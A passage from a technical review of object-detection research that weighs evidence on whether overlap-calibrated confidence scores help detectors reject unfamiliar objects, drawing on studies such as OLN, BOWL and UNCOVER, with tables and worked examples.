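For each box, the method finds the higher-scoring box of the same class that overlaps it most. A function then computes the box's new score from its original score and this overlap. The function is trained to output 1 for true positives and 0 for false positives, and a second box on the same object counts as a false positive. It therefore learns to lower the scores of likely duplicates, which makes NMS unnecessary.

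A Faster R-CNN on COCO had an AP of 13.6 without duplicate removal and 40.8 with ordinary NMS. The new method reached 41.4, about the same as the best version of soft NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them.

The calibration results are less convincing. The calibration error, measured as in D-ECE, was 0.03% for the new method and 0.22% for NMS followed by ordinary calibration. But it was only 0.11% for ordinary calibration without removing duplicates, even though that detector was nearly useless. Its many low-scoring duplicates probably lower the average error, as dummy detections do.

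Because the function has a second input, it can reorder boxes and so could change AUROC, but there is no obvious reason for AUROC to improve. A giraffe with a single box has no higher-scoring box near it, so it gets the same new score as a solitary horse with the same original score. The function may also lower the score of a horse standing partly behind another horse. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer in scenes much more crowded than the calibration images, and that scores may become overconfident or underconfident when the data change. They did not test unknown classes.

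### Changed conditions, not unknown classes

The papers on calibration losses report many "out-of-domain" results. These tests all use classes the detector has learned, in images unlike those it was trained on, so they are not evidence about rejection. The table shows the tests, with results on Cityscapes images with artificial fog as an example.

| Method | Kinds of domain shift | Error on foggy streets, without and with the method |
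|---|---|---|
| TCD | Computer game to real streets, other driving collections, fog | D-ECE 18.4%, 5.5% |
| MCCL | The same, plus corrupted photographs, clip art, watercolours and comics | D-ECE 11.2%, 9.0% |
| BPC | Fog, other driving collections, corrupted photographs, clip art, watercolours and comics | D-ECE 19.5%, 12.5% |
| Isotonic regression | Fog, corrupted images, photographs from another collection | LaECE0 18.5%, 10.0% |

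The watercolours and comics share six classes with PASCAL VOC, and the tests use only those six. Cal-DETR's four out-of-domain tests also measure detection accuracy, which requires objects of known classes. The experiments with IoU-Net, the IoU-aware detector and Correlation Loss include no out-of-domain tests.

Some unfamiliar objects surely appear in these images. A box on one of them counts as a false positive, so it contributes to D-ECE. But the papers do not report such boxes separately, and there may be too few of them to affect the average.

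The error in fog can also fall without better separation, because lowering every score by the same amount can reduce overconfidence without changing the order of the boxes.

Good overlap calibration in fog could make unfamiliar objects harder to reject. Fog blurs outlines, so boxes on horses fit more loosely and get lower scores. The threshold that keeps 95% of familiar horses then drops, which makes it easier for a giraffe in clear weather to pass.

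## Studies that measured both calibration and rejection

No published experiment seems to have changed only how closely a detector's confidence scores follow box overlap and then measured how well the detector rejects unfamiliar objects. The closest evidence comes from studies that measured both calibration and rejection on the same models, but those models usually differed in other ways too, and most of the studies compared confidence with correctness, not overlap.

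### Four detectors on the same images

Oksuz and colleagues measured both calibration and rejection for four detectors trained on COCO. Their in-distribution test images were 45,000 photographs from the Objects365 dataset, each containing at least one object of a COCO class. They left out photographs with ambiguous objects, such as flasks, which COCO's annotators might have labelled "bottle".

Their OOD test set had about 110,000 images, none of which contained an object from a COCO class. About 46,000 were photographs of house numbers, and 29,000 showed insects, reptiles and other wildlife. The remaining 35,000 came from Objects365 and contained only objects such as hats, lamps and pillows.

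An image's acceptance score was the average of its three highest confidences. All figures below are percentages. The LaECE figures are for the ID test images, before and after fitting a linear regression to each class, and the AP figures are for COCO's validation images.

| Detector | LaECE before | LaECE after | AP | AUROC, all OOD images | AUROC, Objects365 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 43.3 | 17.7 | 39.9 | 94.1 | 83.7 |
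| RS R-CNN | 32.0 | 17.4 | 42.0 | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| ATSS | 15.7 | 16.8 | 42.8 | 94.2 | 84.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 15.9 | 15.7 | 44.3 | 94.7 | 85.7 |

Faster R-CNN's calibration error was almost three times that of ATSS, but their overall AUROCs differed by 0.1 points. If calibration had a large effect on rejection, the AUROCs would probably differ more.

The overall AUROC hides most of the differences, however, because it is an average over the three groups of OOD images, weighted by their size. For Faster R-CNN, the AUROC was 99.8% on house numbers, 97.6% on wildlife and 83.7% on Objects365, so the total is 0.42 × 99.8 + 0.26 × 97.6 + 0.32 × 83.7, or about 94.1. The two easy groups make up two-thirds of the images, and every detector scored above 97% on both. (The paper gives Deformable DETR an overall AUROC of 94.7% in one place and 94.4% in another. Only the first agrees with its results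 on the three groups.)

On the harder Objects365 images, the Spearman coefficient between LaECE and AUROC is −0.4, which is in the expected direction, but nine of the 24 possible orderings of four detectors give a coefficient that low or lower, so this is no evidence of a link. Faster R-CNN had both the worst calibration and the worst AUROC, while ATSS had the best calibration and the second-worst AUROC. In a second test, with detectors trained on driving scenes, ATSS had a much lower LaECE than Faster R-CNN (16.8% against 26.5%) but a marginally lower AUROC on the Objects365 images (95.0% against 95.2%).

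Besides calibration, the four detectors differ in architecture, training loss and how they compute class scores. ATSS multiplies its class score by an estimate of how well it has placed the box, and Deformable DETR trained for 50 passes over the data instead of 36. The detectors also differ in accuracy, which predicts rejection better than calibration does here. The Spearman coefficient between AP and AUROC on the Objects365 images is 0.8.

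Moreover, most of the difference in LaECE could hardly affect AUROC. Linear regression brought the LaECE of all four detectors to between 15.7% and 17.7% without reordering the boxes within a class, so the original gap of 28 points was mainly a difference in the general level of the scores. The small errors that remain correlate with AUROC (−0.8), but they also put the detectors in exactly the same order as AP, and four detectors are too few to tell whether AUROC is related to calibration or to AP.

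### Background training and the image score

Oksuz and colleagues attribute the high AUROCs to the many background regions used in training. A detector's classifier may be trained on a thousand times as many regions that match no object as regions that match one, and it learns to give the background regions low scores. They argue that this keeps the classifier from becoming drastically overconfident on kinds of objects absent from its training data. Their explanation does not refer to calibration.

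The explanation is plausible and would account for all four detectors doing about equally well, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by training a detector on fewer background regions. The explanation also raises a doubt about the test images, because hats, lamps and pillows surely appear unlabeled in many COCO photographs. The detectors may have learned to ignore these particular objects, which would not help them with objects absent from the training images.

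The image score is an average over three boxes, so it depends partly on how many familiar objects the image contains. A photograph of one horse might have confidences of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.37, while a photograph of three horses could average 0.95. This matters here because the ID test images contained about five labelled objects each.

Summing the uncertainties of all of Faster R-CNN's boxes gave an AUROC of 20.9%, far below chance, probably because a photograph full of familiar objects produces more boxes and every box adds to the sum. Averaging the uncertainties of only the two most confident boxes gave 94.4%. Different ways of combining the same confidences thus produced AUROCs more than 70 points apart, while the best and worst of the four detectors differed by 0.7 points.

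### Uncertainty about the box

Two further detectors in the same study, both variants of Faster R-CNN, bear more directly on whether evidence of fit helps with rejection. For each of the four numbers that define a box, they predict a variance, which is an estimate of how far off the number may be. One of them, NLL R-CNN, learns the variance v by minimising

e² / (2v) + ½ log v

where e is the actual error. The expression is smallest when v equals e², so the network learns to predict the squared error it is likely to make. The other, ES R-CNN, uses a different loss for the same purpose.

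If unfamiliar objects give weaker evidence of fit, the predicted variances should be larger on OOD images. The table compares this signal with others by AUROC, in percent. The entropy of the box measures how spread out its predicted distribution is, so it grows with the four variances.

| Uncertainty used for rejection | NLL R-CNN | ES R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − confidence | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 92.4 | 92.8 |
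| Entropy of the box | 87.7 | 86.4 |
| Class and box entropy, simply added | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| Class and box entropy, rescaled and then added | 93.2 | 93.2 |

The box entropies detected unfamiliar images far better than chance, which gives some support to the premise that detectors' box positions are less certain on such images. After rescaling, combining them with the class entropy improved detection slightly over class entropy alone, but ordinary confidence did better than any combination.

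Oksuz and colleagues suggest that the class scores do better because the classifier learns from background regions as well as objects. The box predictor has no correct box to learn from in a background region such as a patch of grass, so its output there depends entirely on generalisation, a weakness IoU-Net shares.

The study used predicted variances rather than predicted IoU, and it did not check how closely those variances matched the real errors. A more accurate estimate of fit might separate the images better. Even so, the result is a reason to expect little from a score based only on how well the box fits.

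### An ablation in which calibration could not matter

Oksuz and colleagues also built a complete system around Faster R-CNN and added its parts one at a time. They measured rejection by balanced accuracy, the harmonic mean of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images rejected.

| System | LaECE (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One score threshold of 0.5 for all boxes | 42.7 | 83.2 |
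| Score threshold chosen for each class with LRP | 41.7 | 83.2 |
| The same, with linear regression to calibrate the scores | 17.2 | 83.2 |
| The same, with a new threshold for rejecting images | 17.3 | 87.7 |

In the third row, the error fell by more than half while balanced accuracy did not change. The system computes an image's uncertainty from the original scores, decides whether to accept the image, and only then calibrates the boxes in accepted images. Calibration therefore could not have affected balanced accuracy, so this result does not show whether calibrated scores would improve rejection.

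Using calibrated scores for the decision would have tested the effect of calibration on it, though only in a limited way. With a single linear function for all classes, the average of three calibrated scores equals that function applied to the original average, so every image would keep its rank. Separate functions for each class could change the ranking.

A single curved, increasing function applied to every box's confidence could also change how images rank by average confidence. For example, an image with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.70, so it ranks below an image with three confidences of 0.72. Squaring every confidence changes the averages to 0.57 and 0.52, which reverses the ranking. The proof that an increasing function cannot change AUROC therefore applies to individual boxes but not to averages over several boxes. Whether the new ranking improves rejection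 would depend on whether familiar images tend to have one or two very confident boxes or several moderately confident ones.

The improvement in the last row came from changing the threshold. The first three systems used the threshold that accepts 95% of COCO's validation images. The last used the threshold that best separated those images from artificial OOD images, which were copies with every labelled object blacked out. On the test images, the share of ID images accepted fell from 98.5% to 94.7%, and the share of OOD images rejected rose from 72.0% to 81.6%. The ranking of the images did not change, so the system only moved to another point on the same trade-off.

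### Five versions of one detector

Comparing versions of one architecture avoids some of the problems of comparing Faster R-CNN with a transformer. Oksuz and colleagues trained five versions of Faster R-CNN to see how common improvements affect the whole system. Calibration varied slightly between the versions, although the study wasn't designed to vary it. LaECE is the error that remained after linear regression, and AP is for the ID test images.

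| Version of Faster R-CNN | LaECE (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 passes over the training data | 16.4 | 88.0 | 24.8 |
| 36 passes | 18.7 | 87.4 | 25.5 |
| 36 passes, images resized at random | 17.3 | 87.7 | 27.0 |
| The same, with a larger basic network | 17.5 | 88.1 | 28.7 |
| The same, with more flexible convolutions | 17.3 | 87.4 | 31.8 |

The first two rows are consistent with the hypothesis. Longer training made calibration worse, probably because it makes networks overconfident, and balanced accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The last two rows fit less well, since balanced accuracy fell by 0.7 points while LaECE improved slightly. All five versions are within 0.7 points of one another in balanced accuracy, and differences that small could easily come from the choice of threshold or from chance in training.

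Across these five versions, AP rose by seven points with no gain in rejection. Among the four detectors, higher accuracy had seemed to go with better rejection of the Objects365 images. The results for the five versions suggest that this link was a coincidence or depends on the architecture, although they use balanced accuracy over all the OOD images, which is a coarser measure.

### Confident predictions of background

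Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*. They tested Faster R-CNN and DETR, again trained on COCO, and found that neither detector could identify new objects from its probabilities.

One study measured calibration separately for each class, including background, by comparing the predicted probability of the class with how often it was correct. A box counted as being on an object if their IoU exceeded 0.5, regardless of how closely it fit beyond that. On COCO's 80 classes, the calibration error was 0.030 for DETR and 0.036 for Faster R-CNN. With only two classes, giraffes and elephants, it was 0.053 for DETR and 0.140 for Faster R-CNN.

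Much of Faster R-CNN's calibration error came from post-processing, which discards low-scoring and duplicate boxes. Without post-processing, its error on the 80 classes was only 0.011, lower than DETR's. On the two-class set, the object scores were too low before post-processing and too high after it. A calibration result for a network's raw boxes therefore may not hold for the boxes a user sees.

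For the OOD test, Huseljic and colleagues used photographs from another collection that contained none of COCO's classes, and computed the entropy of the class probabilities. The detectors gave a high probability to background on unfamiliar objects, and the entropy was even lower than on familiar objects, although the researchers had expected it to be high. DETR was the better calibrated of the two detectors after post-processing, but it had the same problem.

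This seems to contradict the AUROCs of about 94% that Oksuz and colleagues found because the two studies treat the same behaviour differently. Suppose a box on a horse has probabilities of 0.97 for "horse", 0.02 for "cow" and 0.01 for background, while a box on an unfamiliar sheep has 0.97 for background, 0.02 for "horse" and 0.01 for "cow". Both have an entropy of about 0.15, so entropy does not distinguish them. But the highest probability for an object class is 0.97 for the horse box and 0.02 for the sheep box, so a confidence threshold discards the sheep box.

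A low score is enough to reject a box, but not to detect that an unknown object is there. Oksuz and colleagues count such a rejection as a success, because the detector has not reported a horse where there is none. Huseljic and colleagues count it as a failure, because a self-driving car would then treat a road with a flock of sheep on it as empty.

The method also accounts for part of the pessimistic result. When no box matches an object, the evaluation adds a background prediction with a probability of 1 and therefore zero entropy, so a missed object looks like a mistake made with full confidence. The study also presents the OOD results as histograms without an AUROC or an error rate, so readers cannot tell how many unfamiliar objects received confident object labels, like the giraffe that a detector labelled "horse" at 0.96.

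Huseljic and colleagues then retrained the last layers of DETR 100 times on the giraffes and elephants, giving background a different weight in the training loss each time. Raising the weight above its usual value of 0.1 improved calibration and slightly improved accuracy, and the best-calibrated version had a weight of 8.6. Because the versions differed in only this setting, measuring how each one scored unfamiliar objects would have shown whether rejection improved along with calibration, but the paper reports no such measurement.

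Even that experiment would have been hard to interpret. A higher weight on background pushes the detector to score anything doubtful as background, which could improve rejection directly rather than through better calibration. The experiment would also have measured calibration against correctness rather than box overlap, so a detector that gave loose and tight boxes the same scores could still have counted as well calibrated.

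### Image classifiers

Researchers have measured calibration and rejection together more often for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, than for object detectors. A classifier draws no box, so its confidence can be calibrated only against whether the label is correct.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* has the most relevant experiment, because it changed calibration through training. The classifier learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and the OOD images came from TinyImageNet. The training loss included a penalty based on pairs of training images with similar confidence. For each pair, it multiplied the two images' gaps, where a gap is correctness (1 or 0) minus confidence. If the classifier gives a group of images a confidence of 0.9 but gets only 70% right, the average gap is −0.2 and the average product over all pairs is 0.04. If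 it got 90% right, both averages would be zero, so the penalty grows with the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

The penalty cut the calibration error by more than 20% for an ordinary network and by half for a Bayesian network, which averages the predictions of many networks drawn from a learned distribution. Neither network became better at detecting OOD images.

The experiment measured OOD detection by the overlap between the confidence distributions for ID and OOD images. Suppose 80% of ID images and 40% of OOD images get a high confidence, and the rest get a low one. Guessing "ID" for high confidence and "OOD" for low would be right for 80% of the ID images and 60% of the OOD images, and the measure is the average of the two, 70%. It would also be 70% if the two percentages for high confidence were swapped, so unlike AUROC it does not penalise a classifier for being more confident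 on OOD images than on ID images. Even by this lenient measure, the calibration penalty brought no improvement.

Training on outliers added a second penalty that pushed the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes on a set of OOD images. This greatly improved OOD detection but tended to make the classifier's confidence on familiar images less reliable.

The thesis reports one result in favour of the calibration penalty. It added a small network that rejects an image, leaving it unclassified, when confidence and accuracy are likely to disagree. Among Bayesian classifiers that had both this network and training on outliers, the one with the calibration penalty was better at detecting OOD images, better calibrated and more accurate. But this held only when the system rejected more than half of the familiar images, and a detector that rejected half of the familiar objects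 would be of little use. The experiment also used only one pair of image collections.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues report the reverse, an improvement in rejection with almost no change on familiar data. Their method adds to the OOD score only when values in the last layer before the classifier's output are abnormally large. They set the limit 10% above a level that nearly all values on familiar data stay below, so familiar inputs keep almost the same score. Applying the method to the classifier's highest probability raised AUROC by 45.6% on average across five tabular datasets. The OOD inputs were artificial, made by multiplying one variable by a large factor, a situation where confidence is known to fail. Still, the gain came from information that the confidence score lacked, and no measure of calibration on familiar data would have shown it.

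### Calibration when unfamiliar classes are present

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether classifiers calibrated on familiar classes stay calibrated when unfamiliar ones appear. They trained a classifier on six randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. The classifier labelled an image "unknown" if its highest class probability was below a threshold. They averaged the results over five random choices of classes.

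They calibrated the classifier with temperature scaling, fitted on images of the six known classes. This cut the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.011 in a test without unknown classes, but only from 0.346 to 0.230 in a test with them. Results were similar for two other networks. On photographs of house numbers, where the classifier was already well calibrated on known classes, scaling lowered the error with unknown classes only from 0.220 to 0.204.

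A temperature fitted on known classes does not account for accepted images from unknown classes. Suppose the classifier accepts 100 images, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 60 belong to known classes. If it is perfectly calibrated on those classes, it classifies about 54 of the 60 correctly. It is wrong about all 40 others, so its overall accuracy is about 0.54, which is 0.36 below its confidence.

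The study does not report AUROC or FPR95, but its accuracy figure counts unknown images as correct when the classifier labels them "unknown". On the house numbers, that figure was 0.793 both before and after scaling. We can probably learn little about calibration from this, because Lyu and colleagues scaled the confidences of a classifier that already had its rule for rejecting images. As in the ablation with Faster R-CNN, calibration therefore could not change what the system rejected.

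### Segmentation

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) compared older and newer segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes. The test images also included street scenes from India and scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

The newer networks kept more of their accuracy in these conditions, but none stayed well calibrated. Labelling errors were two to three times as high in bad weather and darkness as on ordinary European streets, while calibration error was about forty times as high. Temperature scaling fitted on Cityscapes gave only a marginal relative improvement in calibration on the other images.

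They had more success with a small additional network that chooses a separate temperature for every pixel based on the image's content. It improved calibration under the strongest shifts and made correct labels considerably easier to tell from incorrect ones. It also improved OOD detection, though more modestly.

This is the clearest case among these studies of better calibration coming with better OOD detection, and it is consistent with the formal argument. A temperature that depends on the image can lower the confidence of one pixel more than another, even if both have the same score. The improvement in detection may therefore come from the information in the image rather than from calibration itself.

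The comparison by de Jorge and colleagues is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects, because it counts an image as "OOD" if it comes from India or shows bad weather. They averaged the confidence over all pixels of an image and tested whether it was lower than on Cityscapes. A detector should still detect a horse in fog, so lower confidence on foggy images can be a disadvantage. The more accurate networks were worse at OOD detection, and a small network with an older design detected the shifted images best. A network that handles fog well tends to lose less confidence on foggy images, which makes them harder to distinguish from Cityscapes images by confidence.

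### What carries over to boxes

Some of these findings should hold for detectors because they do not depend on whether the model scores whole images or boxes. Fitting a calibration function on familiar classes provides no information about how often unfamiliar ones will appear. Calibration also cannot change which inputs a system rejects if the system makes that decision before calibrating the scores.

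The failure of the calibration penalty in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* is less certain to carry over to detectors. An ordinary classifier must assign every image to one of its known classes, and it never trains on images that contain none of them. A detector trains on background throughout, which gives it some of the benefit that the classifier got from training on outliers. It may therefore gain less from calibration or respond to it differently.

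To score a tight box around a horse above a loose one, an overlap-calibrated detector has to use the position of the horse's outline, which no classifier learns to do. Learning this could make the detector better or worse at rejecting an unfamiliar object, such as a giraffe, and experiments without boxes cannot show which. The closest evidence comes from the two detectors that predicted their own box errors, where the class score was a better guide to rejection than the predicted error.

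The segmentation result suggests a calibrator for detectors that takes both the score and the image features inside each box as input. It could give a horse and a giraffe different scores even if both started at 0.96. But if it were fitted only on familiar classes, its only examples of unfamiliar objects such as giraffes would be any unlabelled objects the detector had mistaken for horses.

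## Are unfamiliar objects boxed badly, and do overlap scores notice?

The case for rejecting unfamiliar objects by their overlap scores depends on two assumptions, that a detector trained on horses will box giraffes loosely and that it will give those loose boxes low scores. But the detector may draw a tight box around a giraffe, in which case a high overlap score is correct, or it may draw a loose box and still give it a high score.

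Researchers disagree about how well overlap scores work on unfamiliar objects. In *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021) scored boxes by predicted overlap (IoU) instead of class, because they expected the cues for how well a box fits an object to carry over to new classes. In *UNCOVER*, Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) wrote that IoU scores "may not respond well to unknown objects", because they expected a detector to place its boxes less accurately on them.

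Both groups wanted to find unfamiliar objects, such as an obstacle on a road, so for them a high score on a giraffe is a success, but it is a failure when the goal is to reject such objects. Filtering by an overlap score will tend to keep the giraffe if Kim and colleagues are right, and to remove it if Schmarje and colleagues are right.

### Scoring boxes by overlap alone

Kim and colleagues built the Object Localization Network (OLN) by replacing the classifiers in both stages of Faster R-CNN with estimates of fit. The first stage predicts centredness, which measures how close a position is to the middle of an object. For a position at distances l, r, t and b from the left, right, top and bottom of the object's box,

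centredness = √(min(l, r) / max(l, r) × min(t, b) / max(t, b))

The middle of the box has a centredness of 1. A position halfway up it, 30 pixels from the left side and 60 from the right, has a centredness of √0.5, or about 0.71. The second stage predicts the IoU of the finished box, and the final score is √(centredness × predicted IoU).

OLN trains these estimates only on regions near labelled objects, not on background, so its scores for both grass and giraffes depend on generalisation, as IoU-Net's do.

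To test this, Kim and colleagues split COCO's 80 classes into 20 known and 60 unknown ones. They trained on labels for the known classes and measured average recall (AR) on the unknown ones. AR at 100 is the share of labelled objects matched by the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. OLN reached 32.7%, against 25.5% for a Faster R-CNN that treated all known classes as a single class, "object". In one of their example photographs, OLN boxed giraffes that a conventional detector missed.

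The advantage also held on another dataset. After training on COCO, OLN had an AR of 30.6% on the Objects365 classes that COCO lacks, against 23.1% for Faster R-CNN.

### How well the boxes fit

These figures combine how many objects the detector found with how tightly it boxed them, so they do not directly measure tightness. A box with an IoU of 0.74 passes five of the ten thresholds, so it counts as half an object. An AR of 33% could mean that the detector boxed a third of the objects perfectly and missed the rest, or that it boxed two-thirds of them loosely, with an IoU of 0.74.

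Comparing different numbers of boxes helps to separate poor boxes from low scores. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Trained Proposal Networks for the Open World*, repeated the test with the same 20 known classes and reported AR for both groups (in percent):

| Detector | Classes | 10 boxes | 100 boxes | 1,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Known | 45.1 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
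| Faster R-CNN | Unknown | 11.6 | 25.1 | 42.4 |
| OLN | Known | 40.1 | 59.3 | 66.1 |
| OLN | Unknown | 18.4 | 33.2 | 45.0 |

Going from 100 boxes to 1,000 raises Faster R-CNN's AR by 17.3 points on unknown classes but only 4.0 on known ones. Faster R-CNN therefore drew many usable boxes on unfamiliar objects but ranked them below the top 100, although some of the 1,000 boxes will also match objects by chance. OLN leads Faster R-CNN on unknown classes by 6.8 points with 10 boxes but only 2.6 with 1,000, so most of its advantage seems to come from ranking boxes by an overlap score instead of the conventional score, which ranks unfamiliar objects too low.

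Even with 1,000 boxes, OLN's AR is 21 points lower on unknown classes than on known ones. Some of that gap could be due to differences between the two groups in object size or in how crowded the surroundings are. A fairer comparison uses the same objects and changes only whether the detector has learned them.

*Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (Singh, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares OLN with an "oracle" Faster R-CNN, which was presumably trained on labels for all 80 classes. On the 60 unknown classes, the oracle had an average recall (AR) of 52.6%, against 33.2% for OLN. AR was 73.1% against 58.6% for large objects and 37.1% against 18.7% for small ones. Unfamiliarity therefore reduces recall, but OLN kept about four-fifths of the oracle's recall on large objects and only about half on small ones.

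Inkawhich and colleagues also tested OLN on satellite images of ships, training it on either military or civilian vessels. The table gives average recall in percent, summarised over budgets of 10 to 1,000 boxes.

| Ships in the test | Trained on the same type | Trained on the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 69.0 | 38.7 |
| Civilian | 35.6 | 23.0 |

Recall for each type of ship was lower when the detector hadn't been trained on it. But the detector trained on civilian ships had slightly higher recall on unfamiliar military ships (38.7%) than on civilian ships (35.6%). If the higher recall reflects tighter boxes, a score that matched IoU perfectly would rank many of the unfamiliar ships above familiar ones. Overlap can separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones only if the unfamiliar objects get looser boxes than the familiar objects in the same images, and some familiar objects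 are hard to box.

The range of known classes also matters. OLN's AR on unknown classes was 44.8% after training on 40 varied classes, 26.9% after training on five, and 16.4% after training only on animals. The unknown classes differ between these tests, but the trend suggests that a detector trained on a narrow range of classes fails more often on unfamiliar objects.

The best hint about how tightly detectors box unfamiliar objects comes from photographs of objects in a robot's bin. Kim and colleagues labelled every object in 109 of these images, so they could measure AP. The AP of OLN, trained on COCO, fell by about half, from 47.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.50 to 23.0 at 0.75. Between the same thresholds, the AP of the ATSS detector from the reordering experiment fell by just over a quarter on familiar COCO classes, from 57.6 to 41.5. OLN's larger drop fits the idea that boxes on unfamiliar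 objects are looser, but the detectors and images differ, and the bins were cluttered.

Some of these boxes covered only part of an object. OLN boxed the head and the handle of a cleaning brush as two separate objects. A box around the handle fits the whole brush badly, but its sides follow a clear outline. A detector that has never learned what a brush looks like may be unable to tell that the box is incomplete, so it could predict a high IoU when the true IoU is low. A box around a giraffe's head and neck could have the same problem.

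### Why high recall does not settle the matter

OLN's recall shows that its scores rank many unfamiliar objects above background, but rejecting those objects depends on how they rank against familiar ones. Suppose a detector predicts an IoU of 0.90 for familiar horses, 0.75 for unfamiliar giraffes and 0.20 for grass. Its recall of giraffes is high because they rank above the grass, but a threshold of 0.80 rejects every giraffe and keeps every horse. If it predicts 0.90 for giraffes too, their recall is equally high, but the AUROC between horses and giraffes falls from 1 to 0.5.

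Both expectations could therefore be right. Predicted IoU could be lower on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones and still be high enough to find them. The usual test cannot show whether this is so, because Kim and colleagues, like Singh and colleagues, leave boxes on known objects out of the 100 when they measure recall on unknown ones, so the two kinds of box are never ranked against each other.

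Absolute scores are more informative. In *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection*, Pershouse, Miller and colleagues (2023) built OW-RCNN, which adds OLN's estimates of centredness and IoU to Faster R-CNN while keeping its classifier. It labels a region "unknown" if every known class scores below 0.05 and √(centredness × predicted IoU) exceeds 0.69. With 20 classes known and 60 unknown, adding these estimates raised the recall of unknown objects from 0% to 37.6%.

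More than a third of the unfamiliar objects had an overlap score above 0.69 even though the classifier had correctly found no known class. A threshold of 0.69 on the overlap score would have accepted these objects, although the class score alone would have been enough to reject them. Pershouse and colleagues do not report how many familiar objects exceed 0.69, so one cannot compute an FPR95 from this result.

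*Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (Konan, Liang and Yin, 2022) plots the distribution of predicted IoU for a one-stage detector, and the values cluster around 0.90. If most boxes have a predicted IoU close to 0.90, the score can do little to rank unfamiliar objects below familiar ones, unless the low values belong mainly to unfamiliar objects. The plot doesn't show whether they do, because it doesn't separate the two groups.

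Singh and colleagues published example images showing only boxes that scored above 0.75. In these images, OLN found several unfamiliar objects but missed a bed and a laptop. Predicted IoU evidently stays high on some unfamiliar objects and drops on others. None of these studies compared predicted with true IoU on unknown classes, so they don't show whether predicted IoU drops where the boxes are loose.

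### The contrary expectation in UNCOVER

Schmarje and colleagues wanted a score that stays high even when a box fits badly. Their occupancy score predicts how much of a box is covered by labelled objects of any kind:

occupancy = area of the box covered by objects / area of the box

Suppose a box surrounds two parked cars, each filling 45% of it. Its IoU with either car is 0.45, but its occupancy is 0.90. A real-time detector was trained on eight classes of road user from Cityscapes and on added images from LVIS, a collection with many more classes, in which everything outside the eight classes was labelled "out-of-distribution". Occupancy was then compared with predicted IoU and with the detector's built-in objectness score. The table shows the percentage of unknown objects found by the top 100 boxes for unknown objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

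| Test images | Unknown objects | Objectness | Predicted IoU | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Trailers, caravans and movable things such as bins and bags | 13.2 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| BDD100K | Traffic signs and lights | 39.4 | 39.3 | 39.4 |
| Fishyscapes | Lost cargo and similar objects | 48.6 | 52.5 | 58.6 |
| Anomaly | Large, conspicuous objects | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| Obstacle | Conspicuous obstacles | 75.6 | 73.3 | 77.8 |

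Occupancy found more unknown objects than predicted IoU in three of the five tests, and the other two were practically ties. This mildly supports the view that predicted IoU responds less to unfamiliar objects, but some of the differences are tiny. The percentages for the obstacle images suggest a test of about 45 objects, in which case predicted IoU found 33 and occupancy found 35.

The design also makes much of the effect hard to see, because the detector had a class for out-of-distribution objects and used the compared scores only to recover boxes that its ordinary filter would have discarded. An object that the extra class had already detected counts towards recall under all three scores. Results from a detector trained on thousands of outside objects are also a poor guide to how one trained only on familiar classes would perform. Schmarje and colleagues did not measure how tightly the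 boxes fitted or how predicted IoU was distributed on known and unknown objects, so their explanation in terms of fit remains a conjecture.

### What training on background changes

OLN's high scores on unfamiliar objects may come from its use of overlap, from leaving background regions out of training, or both. An ordinary detector learns to give low scores to unlabelled objects, such as a fridge in a kitchen photograph, because it is trained to treat them as background.

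To separate the two explanations, Kim and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN using the labels of the 60 unknown classes to keep their objects out of the background examples. AR at 100 on those classes rose from 25.5% to 28.7%, while OLN reached 32.7% without using the labels. Treating unknown objects as background therefore accounts for perhaps 3 of the 7 points between Faster R-CNN and OLN. The rest probably comes from the change of score and other differences between the networks.

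Singh and colleagues put some background back into OLN's training. They cut unlabelled images into small patches, grouped similar ones using a network trained without labels, and kept the 1,000 most common groups. Patches that recur in many images are usually sky, grass, concrete or bare wall. Their detector, BOWL, gives regions resembling these patches a target of 0 and leaves other unlabelled regions out of this part of the training. AR on the unknown classes rose from 33.2% to 37.5%, because BOWL gave fewer high scores to walls and floors. With all 80 COCO classes known and the other LVIS classes unknown, AR rose less, from 27.4% to 28.3%.

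Training on background therefore does not lower the scores of all unfamiliar things equally. BOWL became better at finding unfamiliar objects when trained with low targets for grass and walls, whereas Faster R-CNN became worse at it when trained with low targets for everything unlabelled. If the goal is to reject unfamiliar objects, the Faster R-CNN result is preferable, at least for objects that appear unlabelled in the training images.

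This limits how far OLN's results apply to other overlap-calibrated detectors. Quality Focal Loss sets a target score of 0 for background, including unlabelled fridges, so a detector trained with it may give unfamiliar objects much lower scores than OLN does. Kim and colleagues did not include such a detector in their comparison.

### Multiplying class confidence by predicted IoU

The product of class score and predicted IoU can behave very differently from predicted IoU alone. The table gives made-up scores for two horses and two giraffes.

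| Box | Class score | Predicted IoU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, tight box | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Horse, loose box | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Giraffe, no known class fits | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Giraffe labelled "horse" | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

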